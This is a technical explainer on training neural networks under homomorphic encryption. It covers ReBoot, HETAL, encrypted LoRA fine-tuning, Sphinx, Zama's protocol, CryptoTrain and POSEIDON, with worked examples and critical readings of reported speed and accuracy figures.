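ReBoot, the CKKS system by Pirillo and Colombo, fits a whole weight matrix into one ciphertext. A small example shows how its alternating row and column layouts work. The example omits the activation function, which acts on each slot separately and so doesn't change the layout.

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the first neuron has weights 3 and 5, and the second has weights 4 and 6. The slots form a grid with two rows:

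1. The first layer has its inputs in separate rows, (1, 1) and (2, 2), and its weights as (3, 4) and (5, 6). Multiplying slot by slot gives (3, 4) and (10, 12).
2. Adding the rows gives the outputs 13 and 16. The rotations leave a copy in each row, so the grid holds (13, 16) and (13, 16).
3. The second layer stores each neuron's weights in one row, for example (1, 2) and (3, 1). Multiplying gives (13, 32) and (39, 16).
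4. Adding across each row gives 45 and 55. After masking and copying, the grid holds (45, 45) and (55, 55), with each number in its own row, as in step 1.

The backward pass uses the same arrangement. If the errors at the second layer's outputs are 1 and −1, the server holds them as (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Multiplying them by the stored activations, (13, 16) and (13, 16), gives (13, 16) and (−13, −16). These are the derivatives for all four weights, each already in the same slot as its weight. To carry the error back, the server multiplies the same errors by the weights and adds the rows, which gives −2 and 1 without transposing the weight matrix.

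Wider layers take almost no extra time until the ciphertext is full. But each image has its own ciphertext, so a larger batch reduces the time per image only for weight updates and refreshes.

ReBoot also shortens backpropagation, but to save levels rather than bits. Each hidden layer learns from its own small classifier (see the section on estimating training costs). ReBoot uses squared error as the loss and takes the prediction minus the correct label as its derivative, which needs no multiplication. After training, the owner can discard the extra classifiers or use them to get an early answer from the first layers. The blocks could also train on separate machines, which Pirillo and Colombo list as future work.

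The version of the method that Pirillo and Colombo published at the AAAI conference in 2026 is the better one to reimplement, because it multiplies the error by 2z + 1, the correct derivative of the activation function z² + z. The extended version instead gives 1 plus twice the error. For z = 2 and an error of 3, that is 7 instead of 15.

### What ReBoot ran under encryption

Pirillo and Colombo tested three networks on images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, using a machine with two Xeon processors and 384 GB of memory.

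| Network | Hidden neurons | N | Time per update | Peak memory | MNIST accuracy, unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eMLP-1 | 32 | 65,536 | 190 s | 76 GB | 94.6% |
| eMLP-2 | 64, 32 | 131,072 | 630 s | 181 GB | 96.4% |
| eMLP-3 | 128, 64, 32 | 131,072 | – | 214 GB | 96.8% |

Pirillo and Colombo's comparison of encrypted and unencrypted training, described earlier, used MNIST. The AAAI version reports the comparison for eMLP-3 over 400 updates, after which the two sets of weights differed by only about 10⁻¹¹. Because the accuracies matched, they ran all further accuracy tests without encryption. At 190 seconds per update and 48 images per batch, even eMLP-1 would need 2.8 days for one pass through MNIST and 138 days for 50.

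The check supports the MNIST figures, though 400 updates cover only a third of one pass. It is weaker evidence for other datasets, where values might leave the range that a refresh supports. When Mihara repeated some of the tests without encryption, MNIST accuracy was slightly higher than Pirillo and Colombo's. On a breast cancer dataset, Mihara got 96.4% where Pirillo and Colombo got 99.0%, and all ten runs diverged when the inputs were scaled differently. Choosing the pass with the best test accuracy raised Mihara's figure to 99.3%. Pirillo and Colombo don't state how many passes they used, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

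The first of the paper's two headline comparisons is that ReBoot cuts training time by a factor of up to 8.83. The baseline is a TFHE network by Yoo and Yoon that has one neuron per layer and takes 1,681 seconds per training step. ReBoot's network, eMLP-1, has thousands of weights, so ReBoot's advantage is much larger than the figure suggests.

The comparison with Colombo and colleagues has a similar problem. Pirillo and Colombo list 5,034 seconds for one training step of the digit network. This appears to be the time for one image, because the full run took 13,140 minutes to process 50 images three times, or 5,256 seconds per image. ReBoot's 621 seconds for the same network is for a batch. The ratio of the listed times is about 8, but if ReBoot's batch had ten images, as in the accuracy test, ReBoot was about 80 times faster per image.

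The second headline figure, an accuracy gain of up to 6.83 percentage points, comes from comparing ReBoot's eMLP-1, which has 32 hidden neurons, with a TFHE network that has two, on the penguin data. When both had two hidden neurons, ReBoot was 81.2% accurate and the TFHE network was 92.2% accurate. Across the seven comparisons that used the same layers, ReBoot did better in four and worse in three. ReBoot's main advantage is that it makes larger networks practical to train.

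In the extended version of their paper, Pirillo and Colombo call ReBoot the first framework for fully encrypted, non-interactive training of deep networks. This contradicts their own review of earlier work, which describes the BGV system of Nandakumar and colleagues and two TFHE systems as non-interactive. In the AAAI version, they claim only that ReBoot is the first to train multi-layer networks of this kind with CKKS bootstrapping, and none of the earlier systems described here contradicts that. ReBoot also went much further than the 2019 work, which checked a single encrypted batch.

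### A complete run on a graphics card

Mihara's 49-minute run used the released settings for ReBoot's smallest network, including the initial weights, the order of the images and the learning rates. The network has 196 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 16 outputs, six of them padding. Training made ten passes over 4,800 of MNIST's 60,000 images, which required 1,000 updates of 48 images each and 4,000 refreshes. The updates took 2,967 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090.

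The trained network was 90.35% accurate, compared with 90.41% for an unencrypted copy. Both scored below ReBoot's 94.6% because they were trained on far fewer images. Mihara used one set of initial weights, but 90.35% is within the normal variation of unencrypted training, which averaged 90.65% over ten sets, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points.

The same training, with batches of 48 images, took 40.6 hours on 12 threads of a desktop processor. With batches of 64 it took 20 hours and reached 90.36%. Mihara's program reserves space for 64 images in each ciphertext, so batches of 48 leave a quarter of that space empty. They also needed four refreshes per update instead of two, probably because masking the empty positions takes an extra level. Choosing a batch size that fills the ciphertext avoids this overhead.

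In Mihara's run, the largest difference between the encrypted weights and the unencrypted copy grew steadily, from 0.00065 after 100 updates to 0.0066 after 1,000. ReBoot's weights stayed far closer to the unencrypted ones because ReBoot refreshes everything twice for precision. Mihara's larger errors didn't noticeably reduce accuracy in a run of this length. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach about 0.07 after 10,000 updates, and nobody has tested whether training still works at that point.

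Mihara also ran ReBoot's released code on the same desktop processor, using 1,008 full-size MNIST images:

| Program | Images per batch | Time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBoot | 48 | 3,600 s | 75.1% |
| Mihara | 32 | 3,017 s | 75.8% |
| Mihara | 64 | 1,608 s | 73.6% |

At similar accuracy, Mihara's program was only 16% faster. Most of the improvement from days to minutes therefore comes from the graphics card.

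The two programs also differ in security. Pirillo and Colombo aimed for 128 bits of security when they chose ReBoot's parameters, following a published standard. Mihara estimates that the released version provides about 121.5 bits, because its key has only 192 nonzero coefficients, and that Mihara's own parameters provide about 129. Breaking ReBoot's encryption would still be infeasible, but ReBoot might need slower parameters to match Mihara's security, and Mihara's program would run more slowly if it matched ReBoot's precision.

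Even the GPU run took about 8,000 times as long as ordinary training would on one processor core, which is far less powerful than the GPU. Processing the 48,000 images takes about 680 million multiplications, which one core can do in roughly 0.4 seconds without encryption.

At 62 milliseconds per image, one pass through all of MNIST would take about an hour on this graphics card, and 50 passes about two days. In Mihara's unencrypted tests, that much training gave about 95% accuracy. Mihara hasn't yet completed encrypted runs for networks with two or three hidden layers.

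Other work from 2026 addresses parts of the problem. Njungle and colleagues report only inference, although their title includes "encrypted training". *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent still converges when polynomials replace the activation and loss functions. It also gives a way to choose training settings without looking at the data, which would help a server that can't see the loss.

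### Measured and extrapolated times

The next table shows what each group ran on encrypted data and, separately, how long one pass through 60,000 images would take at the same speed. The extrapolations assume 48 images per update for ReBoot and no change in speed over a longer run.

| System | Measured under encryption | Extrapolated to 60,000 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nandakumar and colleagues, 64-32-16-10, insecure parameters | 1 update: 40 minutes | 28 days | 96%, unencrypted |
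| Colombo and colleagues, 16-4-2-3 | 50 images, 3 passes: 9 days | 10 years | 91.9%, encrypted |
| Pirillo and Colombo, eMLP-1 | 1 update: 190 seconds | 2.8 days | 94.6%, unencrypted |
| Pirillo and Colombo, eMLP-2 | 1 update: 630 seconds | 9 days | 96.4%, unencrypted |
| Mihara, processor, batches of 48 | 4,800 images, 10 passes: 40.6 hours | 2.1 days | 90.35%, encrypted |
| Mihara, graphics card, batches of 48 | 4,800 images, 10 passes: 49 minutes | 1 hour | 90.35%, encrypted |

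The fairest speed comparison is between Mihara's processor and graphics card runs, because the program, network and security are the same. Comparing Mihara's program with ReBoot's on one processor gives a reasonable but rough ranking, because their security and precision differ. The 2019 times don't belong in that ranking, because secure parameters would make each operation at least 40 times slower.

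Accuracy can be compared only between an encrypted run and an unencrypted run of the same network. In every system tested this way, encryption changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy differs between the rows mostly because of image size, the number of training examples and network width.

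## Training only part of a network under encryption

People who adapt a neural network to their own data usually start with a pretrained network, freeze most of its weights and train the rest. This saves memory and time even without encryption, and under encryption it also avoids many of the slowest operations.

In full training, the weights are ciphertexts from the first update on. A frozen weight never receives an update, so it stays unencrypted. The server can multiply a ciphertext by it without key switching and never has to refresh the weight. If all the frozen layers come before the trained ones, the backward pass can stop at the first trained layer, because no earlier weight needs a derivative.

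### Counting the savings

The digit network from earlier sections has 784 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. Suppose its first layer comes from a public network for similar images, and the server trains only the 640 weights of the second layer. The data owner applies the first layer before encrypting, so the server receives 64 numbers per image instead of 784. The table compares one such update on 32 images with the earlier estimate for the whole network.

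| | Whole network | Second layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 50,816 | 640 |
| Key switches | 965 | 194 |
| Levels per update | 8 | 3 |
| Ciphertexts to refresh | 3 | 1 |
| Updates per refresh | 1 | 2 |
| Word multiplications (estimate) | 500 billion | 90 billion |

Of the 194 key switches, 12 are for the forward pass, 22 are for the derivatives, and 160 are for summing the results of the 32 images and copying the totals. The three levels come from setting H to 0 in Pirillo and Colombo's formulas. A refresh restores eight levels, enough for two such updates.

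The server trains 79 times fewer weights but does only about six times less work, because even 640 weights take up a whole ciphertext. Larger models save more, since their weights fill hundreds of ciphertexts.

A frozen first layer produces the same output for each example in every pass through the data. The data owner can compute and encrypt these outputs once, and the server can reuse the ciphertexts until training ends.

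### Training only the last layer

Jin, Ragab and Aung used this approach for machine vibration data in *Secure Transfer Learning for Machine Fault Diagnosis under Different Operating Conditions*. A network that recognises faults under one set of operating conditions becomes less accurate under another. Jin and colleagues kept the network's feature extractor, which is everything except the final classifier, and retrained the classifier on encrypted data from the new conditions. Accuracy rose by up to 20% in fewer than ten passes, which took about 3.85 hours on an ordinary server.

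*HETAL* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to larger datasets. The data owner runs a public model on each image or sentence to get 768 features. The owner encrypts these because attackers have reconstructed faces from such features and recovered 50 to 70% of the words in a text. The server then trains a classifier with one weight for each pair of feature and class, and one bias per class, for a total of 7,690 numbers for the ten digits in MNIST.

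The table gives results on a single Nvidia A40 graphics card. The last two datasets contain photographs of skin lesions and requests to a voice assistant, respectively.

| Dataset | Training examples | Passes | Time | Accuracy, encrypted | Accuracy, unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 52,500 | 7 | 57 min | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43,750 | 9 | 52 min | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Face masks | 2,849 | 22 | 9 min | 95.5% | 95.5% |
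| DermaMNIST | 7,007 | 23 | 19 min | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| SNIPS | 13,084 | 14 | 21 min | 95.0% | 94.4% |

On MNIST, this is about 9 milliseconds per image per pass. Mihara's program took 62 milliseconds on a network with a similar number of weights, but that network had a hidden layer, and the program used batches of 48 images instead of 1,024.

Matrix products took 18% to 55% of the training time. HETAL speeds them up by tiling the smaller matrix to fill the ciphertext and by using the imaginary part of each slot. For one product with a batch of 2,048 examples and 16 classes, HETAL needed 456 rotations and 1.2 seconds, compared with 8,703 rotations and 12.6 seconds for an earlier method.

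Softmax was the other obstacle. On MNIST, the largest score entering it grew from 0.38 to over 100 during training, but the approximation by Jin and colleagues worked only between −4 and 4. Clipping large scores doesn't work because it can make different scores equal. For example, the scores (8, 10, 13) should give probabilities of 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946, but clipping them to a maximum of 8 gives (8, 8, 8), and each probability becomes 1/3.

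HETAL first subtracts an approximate maximum, which gives (−5, −3, 0). It then compresses very negative scores into the range that the softmax polynomial covers. A score of −100 might become −8, which hardly matters because both correspond to a probability near zero. The method covers scores from −128 to 128. In tests, its largest error was 0.022 and its average error was below 0.005. Finding the maximum is practical here because there are at most ten classes.

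HETAL also lets the owner check the loss and stop training, as suggested earlier for full training. After each pass, the server sends the owner the encrypted scores for a validation set, which total at most 8.8 MB. In these tests, training stopped after three passes without improvement.

Encryption slows training on MNIST by about 1,000 times, if the unencrypted time is estimated from the number of multiplications. Training the classifier takes about 5.7 billion multiplications, which one processor core could do in roughly three seconds at the speed assumed for Mihara's network. The measured slowdown is only 18 times, but it compares encrypted training on a graphics card with an unencrypted version that took 194 seconds on a processor, using the Python library NumPy.

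The same count raises doubts about when last-layer training is worth outsourcing. At its usual settings, ViT-Base, the image model in these tests, takes roughly 17 billion multiplications to extract the features of one image, more than the classifier needs for its entire training. An owner who can run the extractor on 52,500 images can therefore easily train the classifier too. Lee and colleagues intend the method for owners who lack the expertise to train a model, and for servers that want to keep their training settings secret. It could also combine data from several owners who can't show their data to each other, though they would need to split the secret key.

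Training more than the last layer has proved harder. Chiang (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning*, describes a design for networks with two hidden layers, but the only encrypted run with reported results trained a model with no hidden layers. That run used features from 128 images of digits. Without bootstrapping, it had to stop after two updates, which took about 22 minutes. The model was 21.49% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. *I can't see it but I can Fine-tune it* (2024) builds on HETAL's matrix products and softmax to fine-tune transformers.

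### LoRA: small trainable matrices inside a frozen model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes an inner layer of a model by adding the product of two thin trainable matrices, A and B, to the layer's frozen weight matrix W. For an input x, the layer computes xW + (xA)B.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let A be the column (0.1, 0.2) and let B be the row (1, −1). For x = (5, 6), the frozen part gives xW = (23, 34). The added part gives xA = 1.7, and multiplying that by B gives (1.7, −1.7), so the output is (24.7, 32.3). Training changes only A and B. In a layer with a 768 × 768 matrix, W has 589,824 weights. If A has two columns, A and B together have 3,072.

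In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small BERT-style model this way without the data owner's help during training. The model has two transformer layers and 12 attention heads, and takes inputs of 128 tokens. The owner converts the tokens into lists of numbers and encrypts them. The server does the rest with CKKS, training the final classifier and LoRA matrices for the queries, keys and values. Multiplying an encrypted text by a 768 × 768 matrix took 0.28 seconds with unencrypted weights and 1.26 seconds with encrypted ones. LoRA also reduced the number of ciphertexts holding trained weights from 368 to 15.

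This made an adaptive optimiser practical. Rho and colleagues used a version of AdamW, a variant of Adam, that replaces 1/(√v + ε) with 1/√(v + ε), where v is Adam's running average of the squared derivatives. They raised the constant ε from 10⁻¹² to between 0.0002 and 0.4 so that their approximation of the inverse square root didn't have to cover tiny values. The larger ε makes the optimiser less adaptive. With ε = 0.4, raising v from 0 to 0.01 changes the result only from 1.58 to 1.56, so every weight gets nearly the same step size.

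The second change was to replace softmax in the attention layers with a Gaussian kernel. For a query q and a key k of length n, it computes

exp(−‖q − k‖² / (2√n)),

where ‖q − k‖² is the squared distance between them. If q = (1, 2), the nearby key (1, 1) gets a weight of 0.70 and the distant key (4, −2) gets 0.0001. The exponent is never positive, so the result can't exceed 1, and the server needs neither a maximum nor a division. Computing the kernel for 12 attention heads took 1.44 seconds, compared with 8.99 seconds for softmax.

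Rho and colleagues timed both changes on one text and one Nvidia RTX 4090. The fine-tuning times include an optimiser step.

| Design | Fine-tuning | Inference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, softmax | 423.6 s | 61.8 s | 6.8 |
| LoRA, softmax | 77.0 s | 42.4 s | 1.8 |
| LoRA, Gaussian kernel | 61.0 s | 26.5 s | 2.3 |

Together, LoRA and the kernel made fine-tuning 6.9 times faster and inference 2.3 times faster. LoRA alone made fine-tuning 5.5 times faster but inference only 1.5 times faster, because 70% of its saving was in the optimiser, which inference doesn't use. The kernel saved 16 seconds in both, because it only speeds up the forward pass. The backward pass can reuse the values that softmax has already computed. This saving was 38% of the inference time but only 21% of the fine-tuning time.

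In complete runs on eight graphics cards, training was only about four times faster. Each update covered 16 texts, so the saving in the optimiser mattered less. One pass took from 7.1 hours for MRPC, a small dataset of sentence pairs, to 202 hours for QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question.

The next table shows each effect on accuracy separately. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and guessing scores 0. SST-2 tests whether it can tell if a film review is positive.

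| Training | CoLA | SST-2 | QNLI | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, softmax, unencrypted | 0.269 | 0.899 | 0.838 | 0.707 |
| All weights, kernel, unencrypted | 0.264 | 0.891 | 0.829 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, kernel, unencrypted | 0.188 | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.677 |
| LoRA, kernel, encrypted | 0.158 | 0.819 | 0.783 | 0.662 |

The kernel made little difference to the scores. Freezing most of the weights lowered the average by 3.3 points, and encrypted training lowered it by another 1.5. Part of the second drop may be due to chance, because the unencrypted scores are the best of ten runs. Rho and colleagues call the total reduction minimal, but the error rate on SST-2 rose from 10% to 18%.

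### A faster version of the same design

*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps this design but rearranges the computation. It interleaves a batch of texts so that neighbouring slots hold the same position in different texts. For 16 texts, this reduces the key switches needed to multiply by the frozen query, key and value matrices from 102,480 to 480 per layer. FELID also combines refreshes with activation functions, which helps cut refreshes per update from 2,300 to 919.

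An update on 16 texts took 651 seconds on one Nvidia H200, compared with 5,238 seconds for the older method on the same card. At the faster speed, one pass over a thousand texts would take about 11 hours.

The eightfold gain fairly measures the benefit of the new arrangement, but not progress since the earlier publication. Rho and colleagues used a proprietary library, and their published times imply about 820 seconds for 16 texts on a single RTX 4090. Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild the method with an open library, in which a refresh took almost half a second, compared with 0.06 seconds in the original, or 0.14 for values with a wide range. FELID's arrangement might run much faster with the proprietary library, but nobody has published that test.

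FELID averaged 0.746 on three tasks with the Gaussian kernel, close to the 0.754 for full unencrypted fine-tuning with softmax. The three tasks don't include CoLA, SST-2 or QNLI, where the earlier system's scores dropped the most.

Other designs give the data owner more of the work. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), from the company Zama, describes a protocol in which the data owner keeps the LoRA matrices. Encrypted federated LoRA divides training among several data owners. The next section covers both designs.

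### Readable weights with added noise

Frozen weights can stay readable because they don't depend on the private data. *Sphinx* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues) trains all the weights but still leaves most of them readable, using differential privacy to limit what the weights reveal about the data. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the result depends only slightly on any one record. The parameter ε, unrelated to the one in AdamW, sets the limit. With ε = 2, including a particular image in the training data can make any result at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, apart from a small allowance called δ.

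One update works as follows:

1. The owner sends an encrypted batch of images.
2. The server multiplies them by the readable weights and adds encrypted biases. The owner decrypts the results, applies the activation functions and encrypts them again.
3. The server computes encrypted derivatives for each image. It updates the biases itself and sends the derivatives for the other weights to the owner.
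4. The owner decrypts these, limits their size, averages them, adds noise and returns the result unencrypted.

The server never sees an image or an exact derivative, but it can read the noisy weights after every update. The biases are therefore the only part of the model that Sphinx keeps secret. The privacy guarantee also applies to each record separately, so a patient who contributes fifty images has much weaker protection than one who contributes one. Patterns shared by many records remain visible because the network has to learn them.

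Training was about 35 times faster than with all weights encrypted. In both versions the owner computed the activation functions, so neither needed bootstrapping. Using readable weights accounted for a factor of seven to eight, and skipping most rescaling and key switching accounted for most of the remaining speedup. A batch of 500 MNIST images took 390 seconds with one thread on each side, or 13 hours for a pass through 60,000 images. Traffic was 18.3 MB per image, or 1.1 TB per pass.

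Stronger privacy requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy was 92% with ε = 0.5 and 96% with ε = 2, compared with 98.5% without protection. On CIFAR-10, it was 54% with ε = 2 and 72% with ε = 12, compared with 78.8% without protection. The guarantee at ε = 12 is very weak, because e¹² is about 163,000.

Encrypting the biases also seems to help against practical attacks. Tian and colleagues tried to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from noisy derivatives. Some images were still recognisable at the highest noise level tested when the biases were readable. Hiding the biases made reconstruction much less successful, though the experiment covered only one attack.

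### Choosing what to train

The options differ most in who needs access to the base model.

| Option | Requirement for the base model | Measured loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, HETAL | The owner runs it on unencrypted data | At most 0.5 points from encryption, plus any loss from freezing |
| LoRA, Rho and colleagues | The server runs it, and the owner needs only the token embeddings | On average 3.3 points from freezing and 1.5 from encrypted training |
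| All weights, Sphinx | None, though the CIFAR-10 test started from pretrained weights | 2.5 to 6.5 points on MNIST, 7 to 25 on CIFAR-10 |

A provider that wants to keep its base model private can use LoRA but not HETAL. But an ordinary pretrained transformer can't be used as is for this kind of LoRA. Rho and colleagues pretrained their model with a penalty for values outside the ranges of their polynomials, and Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing BERT model by training it further on unencrypted text.

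Freezing lowers accuracy the most when the private data differ from the data used for pretraining. An extractor trained on everyday photographs may discard details that distinguish two skin diseases, and no classifier can recover them. The encrypted and unencrypted classifiers then level off at the same low accuracy, on the training data as well as the test data, and more passes or higher precision won't help.

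HETAL's result on DermaMNIST fits this pattern. Accuracy was 76% with and without encryption, and a larger extractor added less than one point. But skin lesions may be hard to tell apart in these images. Only a comparison with full training could show how much of the error comes from freezing the extractor.

A data owner can make that comparison on an unencrypted sample before starting an encrypted run. If full training does much better than partial training, the base model doesn't suit the data, and the owner needs a better one or more trainable weights. If partial training does well on the sample but the encrypted run is less accurate, the likely causes are low precision or values outside an approximation's range. With Sphinx, the added noise can also make accuracy fluctuate from pass to pass. At the highest noise level, accuracy on MNIST quickly reached 88% and then rose slowly and unevenly.

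## Moving part of the work out of homomorphic encryption

Freezing most of a network reduces the computation done under encryption, but refreshes and activation functions still take up much of the remaining time. Several designs do these steps outside homomorphic encryption. Depending on the design, the data owner must then stay online, rely on other parties not to collude, reveal a combined result, or trust a chip maker.

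### The data owner refreshes the ciphertexts

Instead of bootstrapping, the server can send a ciphertext to the data owner, who decrypts and re-encrypts it, as in two of the training designs mentioned earlier. The server learns nothing from this, because it only receives another ciphertext.

In the digit network, one update uses eight levels, which fit into a ring of N = 32,768 without bootstrapping. The 50,816 weights fill four ciphertexts. The server sends each ciphertext with a single prime left, which takes 0.4 MB, and the owner returns 1.8 MB for each, with a seed in place of the random half. Refreshing all the weights takes about 9 MB of traffic, or 0.7 seconds at 100 megabits per second.

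Bootstrapping the same weights takes about 130 seconds on one processor thread, so the owner's help is worth having if the server has no GPU. With a B200, bootstrapping takes about 0.04 seconds, far less than sending the data over an ordinary internet connection. Ten passes through MNIST in batches of 32 would also require 165 GB of traffic, and the owner would have to stay online for all 18,750 updates.

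The owner sees the intermediate values, which is a problem if the model belongs to the server. The server can hide a value by adding a random number to it. For example, the server adds 412 to 7, the owner refreshes 419, and the server subtracts 412 under encryption. This works because a refresh leaves the number unchanged, but it fails for activation functions. If the hidden value is −7, the owner applies ReLU to 405 and returns 405, and the server ends up with −7 instead of 0.

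### The data owner computes the activation functions

An owner who can see the intermediate values can compute the activation functions exactly instead of approximating them with polynomials. Zama's protocol in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* uses this approach for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1.2 billion weights. One or more servers multiply encrypted activations by the model's public weights. The owner decrypts each result, adds the contribution of the private LoRA matrices, applies softmax or another nonlinear function, and encrypts the input for the next multiplication. The backward pass handles derivatives the same way. Because the LoRA matrices stay on the owner's machine, the owner can train them with Adam or any other optimiser.

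Each ciphertext is multiplied only once, by unencrypted numbers, so a ring dimension of N = 2,048 and a 39-bit modulus are enough. An encrypted input is only about five times as large as the 8-bit numbers it holds.

One encrypted training step on a single 16-token text took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU (an RTX 4060), or 216 seconds per token. The encrypted run lasted five steps, and its loss closely followed that of an unencrypted run. The evidence that training converges comes from 2,500 unencrypted steps with the same 8-bit arithmetic. These reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.2391, compared with 1.2381 at full precision. Reaching that perplexity required a separate scale for every token's activations and every channel of the weights. With one fixed scale per matrix, perplexity was 33. Under encryption, 2,500 steps of 16 tokens would take 100 days.

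Additional servers would shorten this almost in proportion, because they can work on different tokens, but the traffic would stay the same. Counting the ciphertexts for every weight matrix in the model's 16 layers gives about 8 MB per token. A million tokens would therefore require 8 TB of traffic, which would take about a week at 100 megabits per second even if the servers computed instantly. Zama's traffic estimate is too low because it includes only half of each ciphertext that the server returns.

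The owner should also check whether outsourcing saves anything. Without encryption, the 16-token step takes about 40 billion multiplications, which one processor core could do in under half a minute at the speed assumed earlier. The encrypted step took about 150 times as long on a GPU. A larger model lengthens both times by about the same factor, so outsourcing makes sense only with hundreds of servers or a model that doesn't fit in the owner's memory.

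The protocol assumes that the server computes correctly but tries to learn what it can. It sees the ciphertexts, their number and their timing.

### Splitting numbers between two computers

If the model belongs to the server, neither side should see the intermediate values. Secret sharing splits each number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and gives one part to each computer. To add two shared numbers, each computer adds its own parts. ReLU is harder because it depends on the whole number.

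Oblivious transfer is one way to compute it. The sender prepares several messages and the receiver picks one. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver doesn't see the others. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 8, with 4 to 7 standing for −4 to −1. The server holds 6 and the customer holds 5, which together represent 3 because 6 + 5 = 11, and 11 modulo 8 is 3.

1. The server picks a random number, such as 2, as its part of the result.
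2. It computes ReLU(6 + c) − 2 for every number c that the customer might hold.
3. The customer uses oblivious transfer to get the entry for c = 5, which is 3 − 2 = 1.

The new parts, 2 and 1, add up to 3, the correct result. The customer has seen only the 1, which looks random without the server's 2. Practical protocols split larger numbers into small pieces to keep the tables short.

Many systems for private inference combine this with homomorphic encryption. The customer encrypts the input, and the server multiplies it by the weights, subtracts a random mask and returns the result. The two sides then hold shares of the layer's output and can apply ReLU. For the next layer, the customer encrypts its share and the server adds its own. This method computes activation functions exactly, avoids bootstrapping and keeps the ciphertexts small. But the two sides have to exchange messages at every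 layer, so these systems run best on fast connections over short distances. The customer also learns the network's layout, though not its weights. Cheetah, from 2022, works this way, and Zama's researchers note that Iron applies Cheetah's method to language models.

*CryptoTrain* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same combination to train a model with one client and one server. The client encrypts each layer's inputs and weights, the server multiplies them, and the client decrypts the products. The two compute ReLU and pooling using oblivious transfer. The tests simulated a 400-megabit-per-second network with a 0.5-millisecond delay, which is typical of machines in the same data centre.

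Xue and colleagues speed up the multiplications by doing the slow part in advance. Suppose the input is 3 and the weight is 5. Before training, the client picks the masks 1 and 2, and the server multiplies their encryptions to get an encrypted 2. During training, the client sends the encrypted 3 and 5, along with the readable differences 3 − 1 = 2 and 5 − 2 = 3. The server computes 3 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 2 = 21 under encryption, using only multiplications by readable numbers. The client decrypts 21 and subtracts 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 15. The client can use each mask only once, because reusing it would reveal the difference between two inputs, so the server still has to do the slow multiplications, but does them before training.

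| Network and data | Passes | Without masks | With masks, training only | With masks, including preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 42 hours |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 25 | 4,351 hours | 528 hours | 1,704 hours |

The paper's main reported speed-up, of up to 8.2 times, excludes preparation time. With preparation included, the small network took longer than before. The large network was 2.6 times faster, mainly because the final version also packs convolutions more efficiently.

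The paper lists 1,475 MB of traffic for AlexNet, which must refer to only a small part of a pass. Over a full pass of 100,000 images, it would be 15 KB per image, hardly more than the 12 KB of the unencrypted image.

The client in CryptoTrain holds all the weights and decrypts every layer's output, so it could apply ReLU directly, without oblivious transfer, or train the network alone. Training LeNet-5 for ten passes through MNIST took 7.4 hours with the server's help, not counting preparation. Without encryption, the same training needs about 750 billion multiplications, which take seven minutes on one processor core. The method would be more useful if the server also had private information to protect.

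### Splitting the key among data owners

Hospitals that want to train one model on all their data can split the secret key. For example, two hospitals could split the earlier LWE key, (1, −1), into (1, 0) and (0, −1). To decrypt a = (300, 517) and b = 69, the first subtracts 300 from b and the second subtracts −517, which gives 286 as before. Each also adds noise, because the exact numbers would reveal its part of the key.

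The hospitals can refresh a ciphertext in a similar way. Each hospital adds a random mask to its contribution, so the combined result hides the message. The hospitals then encrypt this result afresh and subtract the masks under encryption. This replaces the long polynomial evaluation in ordinary bootstrapping with one round of communication.

Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020) trained networks this way in *POSEIDON*. Each party keeps its own data and computes derivatives with encrypted weights, and the parties add up the encrypted derivatives.

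| Data | Network | Parties | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 records with 23 features | two layers | 10 | 8.7 minutes |
| MNIST | three layers, 64 neurons in each hidden layer | 10 | 1.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 50 | 175 hours |

Computation and traffic grow in proportion to the number of parties. The data and the model stay secret even if all parties but one collude, as long as everyone follows the protocol. However, every party has to be online for every refresh, so a single lost connection stops the training. If one party loses its part of the key, nobody can decrypt the model.

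Owners who can't stay online can secret-share their data among two, three or four outside servers, which then train the network together. If enough servers collude, they can reconstruct the data. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, a system of this kind took 84 hours to train LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, twice as long as CryptoTrain took including preparation.

### Encrypting only the updates

In federated learning, each party trains a copy of the model on its own unencrypted data and sends a server only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes and returns the new model. Training runs at normal speed, but the weight changes can reveal the training data, so the parties encrypt the changes before sending them.

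Averaging needs no multiplication between ciphertexts. Suppose three hospitals want to change a weight by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.05. They multiply these changes by 1,000 and encrypt the results, 20, −10 and 50. The server adds the ciphertexts, and the hospitals decrypt the sum, 60, and divide it by 3,000 to get the average, 0.02. If one hospital has more patients and should count for more, it can multiply its change by a public factor before encrypting.

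Since the server only adds, even Paillier's scheme would work. CKKS needs no levels, rotations or key switching here, and a single 60-bit prime with N = 4,096 is enough. The server then does four additions per number instead of one, the smallest overhead of any encrypted computation described so far. A ciphertext takes 30 bytes per number, or 15 with a seed, compared with 4 for an ordinary float.

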